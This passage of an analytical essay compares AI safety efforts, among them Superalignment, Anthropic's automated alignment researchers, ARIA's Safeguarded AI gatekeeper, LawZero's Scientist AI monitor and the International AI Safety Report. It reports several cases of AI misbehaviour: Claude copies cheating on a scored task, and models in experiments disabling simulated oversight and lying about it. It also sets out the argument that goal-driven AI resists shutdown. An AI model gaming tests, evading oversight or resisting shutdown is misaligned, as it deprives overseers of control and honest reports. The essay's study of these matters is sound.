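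Readers who had declined to sign gave several reasons. A commenter who appeared to work at OpenAI thought the statement was too vague to become a good law, since nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, and feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Another had signed the extinction statement but did not want public opinion to decide the matter. A third supported global coordination but did not think a relatively responsible company should stop on its own while others continued. This third reader fitted neither of Tegmark's camps, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called the division counterproductive.

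Tegmark answered the complaint about vagueness by saying that experts could work out definitions once a ban had enough political support. Someone at a leading company had told him that they would sign if they were not afraid for their career. He therefore offered to collect conditional promises so that nobody would have to sign first. For example, ten employees could each agree to sign once the other nine had made the same promise.

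The coalition grew in 2026. In March the institute helped organise *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 34 principles include criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, and the organisations listed on it include trade unions, Christian groups and PauseAI. The institute was also spending $8 million on advertising in five states, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. In September, Aguirre welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN to rein in the race to superintelligence in *Statement* (2026), but said practical solutions were needed.

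That month a British member of parliament introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti cited the 2025 statement as a sign of momentum towards a ban. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, so the citation shows that campaigners found the statement useful, but not that it caused the bill.

### What the campaigns cost

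| Year | What signatories asked for | Signatures | Leaders of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More research on safe and beneficial AI | 11,251 | Three DeepMind founders signed |
| 2023 | A pause of at least six months | More than 30,000 | Altman and Hassabis did not sign |
| 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | 134,015 | No head of a leading US company signed |

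After the institute turned to campaigns, it lost the public support of company leaders, and TAG24 reported fierce criticism from Silicon Valley and the White House. This could mean that it lost the trust it had earned by bringing rivals together in 2015. However, Hinton and Bengio signed in both 2015 and 2025, and the institute gained supporters among unions, churches and conservatives. Five leading companies also answered questions for its December 2025 report on their safety practices, the first time they had done so. The leaders' refusals to sign do not prove that they had lost trust in the institute, because some of them might never have supported a pause, even in 2015, when nobody asked them to.

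Another interpretation is that research grants and campaigns serve different purposes and can share an institution. Krakovna supported both a varied portfolio and the pause, and these positions are consistent because a pause would give slow research programmes more time to produce results. Outside reviewers can also protect applicants from the institute's political views, but those views can still influence which questions it offers to fund and which proposals researchers submit.

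There is little evidence on whether the institute's grants became less varied after 2023. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists an institute competition offering $15,000 for designs of global institutions to govern AI. fundsforNGOs lists a call with the same award and a March 2024 deadline, with proposals to be judged partly on how much they added to knowledge of the coordination problems in reducing AGI risk. Both are much narrower than the 2015 competition, but small awards on one subject may be weak evidence about the institute's other grants. The institute has also funded or supported work outside technical research, including a project to help religious groups express their hopes and concerns about AI. Its list of publications by staff and fellows includes a 2025 philosophical analysis of arguments against existential risk from AI.

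## Superalignment, Safeguarded AI and LawZero, three large bets on one technical idea

In July 2023, less than four months after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, OpenAI announced a different response to the danger, a new team called Superalignment. The team would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. A British government agency and a Canadian non-profit have since made large bets too. The backers of all three programmes promised far more money or computing power than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, so the programmes are a better test of what commitment to one idea can achieve when resources seem plentiful.

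### Superalignment's automated researcher

In 2023 companies relied heavily on training chatbots to give the kinds of answers that people rated highly. OpenAI expected this method to fail for superintelligence because people would no longer be able to judge the answers. For example, a programmer can't check a million lines of machine-written code.

As OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains, the company planned to build an AI that could do alignment research roughly as well as a person. It would then use vast amounts of computing power to run this automated researcher, which would help align more capable systems, step by step, up to superintelligence. Before anyone could trust the first automated researcher, the team had three jobs to do:

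- Train it on work that people find hard to evaluate. Other AI systems would help people find mistakes, and the team would study whether good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they cannot.
- Examine the trained model, using automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings.
- Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the team's methods caught the worst of them.

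Under this plan, people would have to align only one system by themselves, and its work would be simple enough for them to follow. But errors could build up as each system aligned the next. If each handoff had a 95% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time. Critics could also object that the plan begins with building a human-level AI researcher, which a company could use to speed up the race to superintelligence as easily as to make superintelligence safe.

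OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. According to one person familiar with the team, cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody ever settled how to calculate this. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The wording matters a lot in a fast-growing company. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its supply every year, five units a year would be 5% of the supply at first but only about 0.6% by the fourth year.

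According to Kahn's six or so anonymous sources, the team never received anything close to the promised amount, however the promise was read. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Most sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the problem had existed from the start.

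In May 2024 Sutskever and the other co-leader, Jan Leike, left within days of each other. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024), which confirms the shortage but not its size. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team had published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but by Kahn's account it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing.

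OpenAI had set a deadline and a demanding standard of success, which was to convince other researchers in machine learning and safety that the team had solved the problem. But OpenAI named no intermediate result that would show the approach was failing. If the team didn't have enough confidence in its solutions, OpenAI hoped only that the findings would help everyone plan. The company closed the team more than three years before the deadline, so neither the deadline nor the standard made a difference.

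MIRI's leaders gave up their main project in 2020 because they thought the research was going too slowly, but Superalignment ended because its leaders resigned and the company had other priorities. Its closure is therefore poor evidence about whether an automated researcher could work. It is better evidence about the argument that a committed team needs many people for many years, because an organisation can announce that commitment and still reconsider it every quarter.

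### The same idea at Anthropic

Other researchers have since tried part of the plan. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weak teacher. The teacher represents people, and the strong model represents a future system that is smarter than they are. If the teacher scores W on a set of tasks, the strong model could at best score B, and it actually scores S after learning from the teacher, then the share of the gap it recovers is

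(S − W) / (B − W)

For example, if W, B and S are 60, 80 and 75, the strong model has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The nine copies of Claude recovered 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Their best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. However, it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full training system. Some copies cheated, including one that found the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

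Anthropic had given each copy of the model a different, deliberately vague starting point. When it left these out, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still did almost three times as well as the people. A large group of automated researchers may therefore have less variety than we would expect from its size, much like an institute whose staff all learned the subject from the same founder.

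In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours. Anthropic's usual training had closed 72% in the released version. Most of Claude's proposals improved on published methods. Of its proposals for reducing flattery, 98% used the same technique.

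These results make Superalignment's central idea look more promising than it did when OpenAI closed the team. A weaker system can now do useful work on aligning a stronger one. But Anthropic chose problems that a computer could score, and it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training by trial and error. Superalignment also needed automated researchers that people could trust on questions without such scores, like whether a model is hiding its intentions.

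### Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, is spending £59 million on a different idea, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to deploy powerful AI only with mathematical evidence that it would stay within agreed limits.

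Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected that ordinary tests give little assurance about situations the testers did not try. Suppose a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests. The testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, but only in situations like the ones they sampled. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of the form

P(harm | C) ≤ p for every C in I

Here C is a set of starting conditions, I is the whole range of conditions that might plausibly occur, and p is the highest acceptable probability of harm. For an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the method would work roughly as follows:

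1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including its power stations, changing demand and possible faults. People audit the model.
2. They state what counts as safe. They might require, for example, that the AI has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm that would not have happened if it had done nothing.
3. A training process produces a controller whose behaviour is easy to analyse.
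4. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the requirement in every situation the model allows.
5. A small, simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.
6. If the proof is valid, the operators switch the controller on. They keep watching for signs that the real grid differs from the model, and a backup controller can take over.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". Steps 4 and 5 depend on proofs usually being much easier to check than to find. The first step is the weak point because, as Russell and colleagues had described in 2016, the proof's assumptions may be false in the real world. If the engineers forget that a storm can cut two power lines at once, the city may still lose power even if the proof is valid. Dalrymple's answer was to let models include things whose probability nobody knows, to record and review every change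 to the models, and to start in fields that scientists already understand well.

The plan also addressed three objections by name, each with its own part of the programme:

| Objection | How the programme would answer it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can state formally what safety means in the real world | Build tools that let experts without mathematical training write models and safety requirements |
| A provably safe AI could not compete economically | Train a controller with proven limits that beats uncertified ones in simulation |
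| Nobody would use such systems | Get an organisation to run one in practice |

This came closer than OpenAI's announcement to specifying what would count against the idea. If a demonstration failed, outsiders would have known which objection remained unanswered, though Dalrymple did not commit to stopping. The larger aim was to persuade rival developers to use superhuman AI only behind such safeguards. According to Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic analysis, they might agree if the method could make the world safe within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

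### How ARIA changed course

In late 2025 ARIA was about to choose a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple had come to think it would probably choose nobody, because ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled mentioning this to the agency's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a later call. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him before that he could cancel a competition so close to the application deadline.

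ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into the mathematical tools. It later cancelled a second competition, for uses in physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. It said rapid AI progress had falsified one of its hypotheses, that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. A gatekeeper around one approved application offers less protection if anyone can use such a model directly.

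Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure, including code on millions of Android devices. There is some evidence that this can work from an earlier American military programme, in which components with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. Writing such proofs by hand takes so much effort that engineers rarely attempt it for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort.

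In Lakatos's terms, ARIA kept its hard core, the belief that machine-checked proofs can make AI's work trustworthy, and replaced much of the protective belt. This was reasonable, because paying a team to develop abilities that companies would soon supply anyway would have wasted money. But cancelling the two competitions also meant giving up the planned tests of the second and third objections. Faster AI progress does not show that a provably safe controller can compete with an ordinary one, or that grid operators would use it.

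The change also shows how much power one sponsor has. Three officials stopped an £18 million competition in a couple of conversations, about as abruptly as OpenAI's leaders turned down Superalignment's requests for chips. The main difference is that ARIA published its reasons, continued to fund researchers who already had contracts, and kept the money in the programme. Ammann's plan lists doubts that could change the programme's course again, such as whether advanced models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, but it does not specify a result that would end the programme before 2027.

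### LawZero and an AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who leads an international report on the evidence about AI safety, thinks the main danger comes from building agents at all. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop an alternative called Scientist AI. LawZero (2025) describes it as a system that learns to understand the world instead of acting in it, and answers questions truthfully with reasoning people can inspect.

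Companies train most leading models to achieve results, such as completing a task or satisfying a user. Bengio worries that a model can learn hidden aims this way, because deceiving people sometimes helps it succeed. Developers would reward a Scientist AI only for accurate predictions, not for any effect those predictions have. They could then use it to supervise ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and operators would block the action if that probability was too high.

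Choosing the limit would be difficult. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 63%. The estimates would therefore have to be accurate for very rare events, about which any system has little data.

Scientist AI resembles the "tool" that Karnofsky recommended in 2012. Yudkowsky objected that someone else would build an agent anyway. Bengio's plan partly addresses this objection, because a system without goals could act as a guardrail on agents as well as replace them. The companies that make agents would have to use it, however, and Bengio has described the commercial pressure to automate work as "irresistible".

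LawZero's approach, like the other two, uses AI to help check other AI. Safeguarded AI and LawZero also both need an accurate model of the world, so if their models leave out the same way of causing harm, both could approve the same dangerous action. A funder who backed both would therefore have a less varied portfolio than the two programmes' different methods suggest. ARIA's people can at least read and audit the model they rely on, while much of a Scientist AI's knowledge might lie in a neural network that is harder to inspect.

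LawZero started with more than 15 researchers and, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025), about $30 million. Its early donors included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, so it depended partly on the field's usual funders despite its distinctive theory. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts the Canadian share at C$150 million and the German share at €100 million. LawZero (2026) plans to use the money to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing centre in Canada.

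At its launch LawZero said that being a non-profit would insulate it from "market and government pressures". It has no shareholders demanding a product, but it now expects most of its money from two governments. Their ministers spoke of jobs and national control over technology as well as safety, and a new government might not share those aims. If either country withdrew, LawZero would lose about half of the promised sum but could continue on a smaller scale, so no single sponsor can end it as easily as OpenAI ended Superalignment.

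Bengio said in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) that work at LawZero had made him very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic risks share this confidence. His confidence came from a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough, and the article reports no experiment that others could use to judge it. In September 2026 LawZero still described Scientist AI as a system in development. The two governments were therefore paying mainly for a promising argument and Bengio's scientific record. Those are normal reasons to fund early research, but the governments would find it hard to notice if the research went wrong.

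LawZero's launch announcement sets no deadline and names no result that would lead the organisation to give up. Bengio expected success in "a reasonable number of years". Its board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, will help decide whom to work with and how to prevent misuse, questions that matter most if Scientist AI works. Bengio observed that people at AI companies avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, and said he had once done the same. Researchers who join LawZero because they believe in Scientist AI could make that mistake too. LawZero could guard against this by publishing a test in advance, such as catching a stated proportion of harmful actions by an agent that is trying to hide them, and letting outsiders run it.

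### Anthropic's plan for three levels of difficulty

Anthropic had proposed a different way to deal with uncertainty four months before OpenAI announced Superalignment. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the possibility that AI will soon change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It does not assume any one answer to how hard such systems are to make safe, and it plans for three cases:

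- If safety proves easy, existing methods are largely enough, and misuse and social disruption become the greater concerns.
- If the difficulty is intermediate, catastrophe is possible but a great deal of good research could prevent it.
- If safety proves very hard or impossible, Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and raise the alarm, so that governments and others can prevent people from building dangerous systems.

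Anthropic spread its research over several methods, including AI-assisted supervision, mechanistic interpretability and studies of how models generalise from their training. Superalignment, by contrast, would have been most useful in the intermediate case. Suppose the three cases have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, with the intermediate case at 50%. A team that works only on technical solutions then has at most about a 50% chance of making a large difference, however good its research is. Plans for warning the public and dealing with misuse would help in some of the remaining 50%.

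The third case also gives a reason to change course, which neither OpenAI's announcement nor LawZero's does. But Anthropic did not publish probabilities for the three cases or say how much evidence would move it from one to another. Suppose a company starts with a 10% probability that safety is impossible and a 90% probability that it is merely difficult. If three independent methods fail, and each failure is twice as likely if safety is impossible, the probability that it is impossible rises to 47%. Anthropic could have published estimates like these and promised in advance to warn governments at, for example, 40%.

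Without such a promise, the company itself decides when the evidence is strong enough. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the statement, Matuschak complained that the statement does not discuss incentives. Founders, investors and employees all stand to gain from faster AI development, and Matuschak wanted an explanation of why they would resist that incentive. The complaint is most serious in the third case, where Anthropic would have to announce that nobody can make its main product safe. Its researchers could instead treat every failed method as a sign that the intermediate case needs more work, and the three-part plan does not specify when they should stop.

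## The International AI Safety Report, a body designed to report disagreement

Governments can ask companies and research institutes how dangerous AI is, but most of these have a theory or a product to defend. In November 2023, the countries attending the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared summary of the scientific evidence. The British government, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

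The International AI Safety Report must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, but it may not recommend policies. Its neutrality is meant to let governments take different sides using the same evidence, whereas the Kalven Committee wanted universities to stay neutral so that their members could take sides.

### Who writes it

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give most of the power to the chair, Yoshua Bengio. He chooses the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on scope and wording. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominate a member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but cannot block them. Panel members who still disagree with Bengio at the end can have their objections printed in a footnote or an appendix. The rules formally covered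 only the interim version and the first full edition, but Bengio and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for 2026.

Britain will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home for the report (UK government, 2025). The 2025 panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition's list of nominating countries does not include the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

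More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Its senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, who had called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since reviewed drafts, but the writers decide which comments to accept.

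### The comparison with the climate panel

The UK government said the rules drew on the practice of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For example, it can estimate how much warming would follow if countries halved their emissions by a certain date, but it does not tell them to do so. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues explain that keeping AI out of critical systems such as power grids could reduce its benefits, while allowing it in could increase the risk if safeguards fail. They do not say which option a government should choose.

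Governments have more control over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers than over the International AI Safety Report. They approve the summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to reject the findings later but lets them block a sentence they dislike. If 30 governments must all accept a blunt sentence, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that they all accept it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Bengio, as chair of the AI report, can keep such a sentence in, but a government that dislikes it can more easily dismiss it as the opinion of the chair and the writers.

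The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for a separate United Nations panel. An advisory council would aim for consensus, but could amend or approve the text by a two-thirds majority. Under that rule, the blunt sentence in the example above would almost certainly stay in the text. The proposal also provides for notes of dissent.

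The report has not always followed the ban on recommendations. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), makes a mild one in its conclusion, where it invokes the precautionary principle to argue that there is "an urgent need" to build consensus and spend resources on the risks. The 2026 conclusion states that the report does not prescribe what anyone should do.

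### Loss of control in the 2025 and 2026 editions

The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and its successor each have a section on loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Both editions separate what experts agree on from what they dispute, but their wording differs.

| Question | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
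|---|---|---|
| Could today's systems do it? | There is "broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | They lack the capabilities, but show early signs of some |
| How likely is it in future? | Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because it could be so severe | Some experts think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe |
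| How bad could it be? | Some experts take seriously the marginalisation or extinction of humanity | The same |
| Why do experts disagree? | Partly because the evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate | They expect different things of future systems' capabilities, behaviour and uses |

The 2026 summary of opinion no longer separates people who expect loss of control from people who consider it a modest risk. The change may only be meant to save space, but a minister who read the summary would not learn that some experts had recently thought loss of control likely. Neither section reports how many experts hold each view or what probabilities they give, so "some" could mean three people or sixty.

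The International AI Safety Report gives clearer guidance when it states what a disagreement depends on. In 2025 it stated that if AI advanced extremely fast, nobody could rule out systems that could escape control within several years, but that such systems were unlikely in that time if progress was slower. Readers with their own view of the pace of progress can draw a conclusion from this, even though the report does not choose between the two cases.

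The 2025 edition also examines an argument close to MIRI's. An AI whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not fetch coffee once off. Most other goals would give it the same reason. Some mathematical models therefore suggest that if training gives a sufficiently capable system the wrong goals, it will tend to resist control. But some of the key models falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. Nobody can directly observe the "goals" of current systems, either. The report concludes that the models do not show that such behaviour is likely in practice, and that experiments could help settle the question.

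By 2026 the report had more experiments to cover. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues add that this happened in a laboratory, and that models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

### Recorded dissent

The interim version ends with a section called "Differing views", which names one dissenter, Ciarán Seoighe, the panel member for Ireland. Seoighe thought the tone was too negative and could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might make policymakers less likely to listen. Seoighe also wanted more on AI's effects on education, information and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

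The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for objections. The writers may have dealt with the objections before publication. But an objection appears under the panel member's name and country, and some members are government officials, who may prefer to argue in private. The rules therefore allow members to record dissent but don't make it easy. An anonymous poll of the panel and the writers would probably reveal more disagreement, and would also show how many people the phrase "some experts" refers to.

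### Updates between editions

The 2025 edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than any earlier model's. Bengio added a signed note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had thought was out of reach until recently. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the risk assessments were written.

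Later that year the team began publishing short Key Updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), appeared in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their consequences for several risks. In its foreword, Bengio wrote that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year. The second, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. It has a disclaimer, similar to those in the full editions, that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the writers or the supporting governments.

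Updates matter because some reassuring findings depend on what AI cannot yet do. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. It gave agents' failures on longer tasks as one reason loss of control was not yet possible. That reason is weaker now that agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

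### Does the scope favour one view?

An organisation can take sides through its choice of questions, even if it stays neutral on each one. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made this criticism of the first full edition a week after it came out, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). He objected that the edition listed risks without explaining who had chosen them or what might be missing. The edition also concentrated on technical remedies. Dobbe works in the tradition of system safety, which has studied accidents involving software for decades, and he argued that safety belongs to a whole system of machines, operators, managers and laws. On this view, nobody can make an AI model safe in isolation, and "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

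Dobbe acknowledged that the report did recommend looking at whole systems, but pointed out that the executive summary omitted this. Many policymakers read only the summary, so the omission could affect them more than anything in the main text.

The 2026 edition partly answers the criticism. Dobbe was one of its informal reviewers. The chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" is now called "Risk management" and has a new section on how society can withstand and recover from AI failures. The section on loss of control now gives as much weight to where people deploy a system and what they let it do as to its abilities.

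In another respect the scope became narrower. The report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. It explained that a careful summary would be most useful for these risks because the evidence on them was thinnest, and that the United Nations panel would cover broader concerns. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) confirms that the panel's seven subjects include human rights, the environment and child safety. This division of labour is reasonable, but a government that reads only the AI Safety Report could conclude that dangers from frontier systems are the ones that matter.

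### Does careful wording weaken the warnings?

People who expect a catastrophe could object that a text acceptable to so many contributors will understate the danger. The 2026 summary of opinion no longer lists experts who expect loss of control as a separate group, which is some evidence for this. Bengio's own statements are blunter than the report. When the UN panel published its preliminary findings in July 2026, he said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as it became more capable.

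However, Bengio has the final say on wording, so the panel cannot force him to soften a sentence. Seoighe's complaint was the opposite, that the interim version was too gloomy. Criticism from both directions shows that stronger wording would have a drawback, though it does not prove that the balance is right. A sceptical government is more likely to accept that systems have disabled oversight in experiments if it reads in the same document that these systems usually get caught.

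### Should the writers recommend something?

The rules stop Bengio and colleagues from advising governments on how to resolve the "evidence dilemma" over when to act. They say that governments with different needs and values can make their own choices from the same evidence. A recommendation would depend on how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits, and scientists have no special authority to decide that.

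The lack of guidance also has causes other than the rule. Bengio and colleagues admit that it is difficult to say how dangerous a model would have to be before governments should require safeguards against loss of control. They also found little evidence about which measures would make society more resilient. Without the rule, they could have given their opinions on these questions, but ministers might have mistaken those opinions for findings.

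Bengio gives his own opinions elsewhere. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that safeguards were developing too slowly, which put the ball "in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he added that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI. This distinction lets him speak freely without committing the other contributors to his views, but newspaper readers may not notice it.

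### The chair's other positions

Bengio is also the scientific director of LawZero, which is trying to build an AI without goals of its own. If governments come to believe that AI agents are likely to escape control, they will see more value in LawZero's approach. Bengio therefore has a stake in how the report describes the danger, even if he founded LawZero only because he was already worried about it.

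Several procedures limit the effect of this interest. The 2026 edition prints his LawZero affiliation beside his name, and the rules require openness about contributors' interests. Other people write the chapters, and reviewers from governments, companies and charities read the drafts. The ban on recommendations prevents the report from urging governments to fund LawZero. In the section on loss of control, AI without goals gets two sentences in a list of research directions, and the writers do not rank it above the others.

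But the chair both chooses the writers and approves the final wording, and the 2024 rules do not require him to hand over decisions about a method he is developing. Another senior scientist could make the final decision on passages about that method. The interim version marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, and the team could add a similar mark for work by contributors' own organisations.

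Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The AI Safety Report can keep a narrow scope partly because the panel has a broad one. Governments may treat agreement between the two as confirmation, but that confirmation is weaker because they share a chair.

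## Publication and independence rules at research institutes and AI companies

Like the International AI Safety Report, research institutes and AI companies rely on experts who have interests of their own, but they mostly write and enforce their own rules. When they promise independence, they may mean any of three things:

- Funders cannot influence what the organisation finds or publishes.
- Staff can publish or say things their managers dislike without losing their jobs.
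- The organisation itself stays neutral on disputed questions.

### Who may pay

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that studies AI regulation and the control of computing power. According to IAPS's *Governance*, it accepts no money from for-profit organisations, and no other money that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. It answers to the board of Rethink Priorities, the larger think tank that runs its operations. The board could check a list of donors to confirm that none are for-profit organisations, but the policy does not specify who judges whether other money might compromise IAPS's independence.

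The rule allows IAPS to rely heavily on one foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $2.9 million grant for IAPS's salaries and running costs, and also recommended $828,000 in April 2024. IAPS could therefore refuse all money from AI companies and still depend on Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also refused donations from for-profit organisations, under rules it published while the charity Effective Ventures was its legal parent. GovAI asked anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the relevant decision, and anyone with a strong one not to offer opinions that might bias it. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, had an obvious conflict because he chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind as head of long-term AI strategy and governance. The ban on company donations did not cover his DeepMind salary. The director,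 Ben Garfinkel, made most final decisions, under the authority of Effective Ventures' trustees. GovAI is now an independent non-profit.

Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and charges the organisations it works for, so it cannot refuse all company money. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any fee that depends on the results. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation take no part in evaluating it.

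Evaluators that follow these rules still want to be hired again. Suppose a company buys four evaluations a year at $200,000 each, and a damaging report would lower the chance that it renews from 90% to 60%. The report would cost the evaluator an expected $240,000, even though no fee depended on the result. Apollo Research's norms name no outside body that checks whether staff follow them. Open Philanthropy helped start Apollo with a $1.5 million grant, but in January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Such a business may have investors to satisfy as well as clients.

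The Partnership on AI accepts corporate funding and relies partly on its board to keep it independent. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to the organisation's *Transparency and Governance*. If the board votes by simple majority, the company directors can together block any proposal but need outside support to pass one. The organisation promises that its partners will "never individually dictate" its decisions, but this does not rule out several partners doing so together.

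### Who may speak, and for whom

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, takes no money from corporate donors and does not let its funders dictate its research areas or findings. These rules protect its freedom to take sides, and it does not try to be neutral. It looks for opportunities to change policy and works with a coalition of allies to use them.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has a rule closer to the Kalven Committee's. Its *Intellectual Independence Policy* bars it from lobbying and from adopting or advocating positions on particular matters, although it still publishes research and recommendations. IST also discloses its donors and publishes its audited accounts, so outsiders can look for signs of influence. The rule is hardest to apply when a report with recommendations carries the institute's name, because readers may attribute the recommendations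 to the institute.

IAPS calls itself nonpartisan, which means only that it favours no political party. Its *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* promises concrete recommendations and describes both public and non-public work. Confidential briefings can be useful to officials, but outsiders cannot check them for a funder's influence.

Apollo also keeps new projects secret by default, as MIRI did after 2018. Staff must justify sharing them, because some results could be dangerous if misused. But a rule for withholding dangerous results can also be used to hide embarrassing ones. Apollo could reduce suspicion that it does this by reporting each year how many evaluations it withheld, and how many of those it withheld at the client's request.

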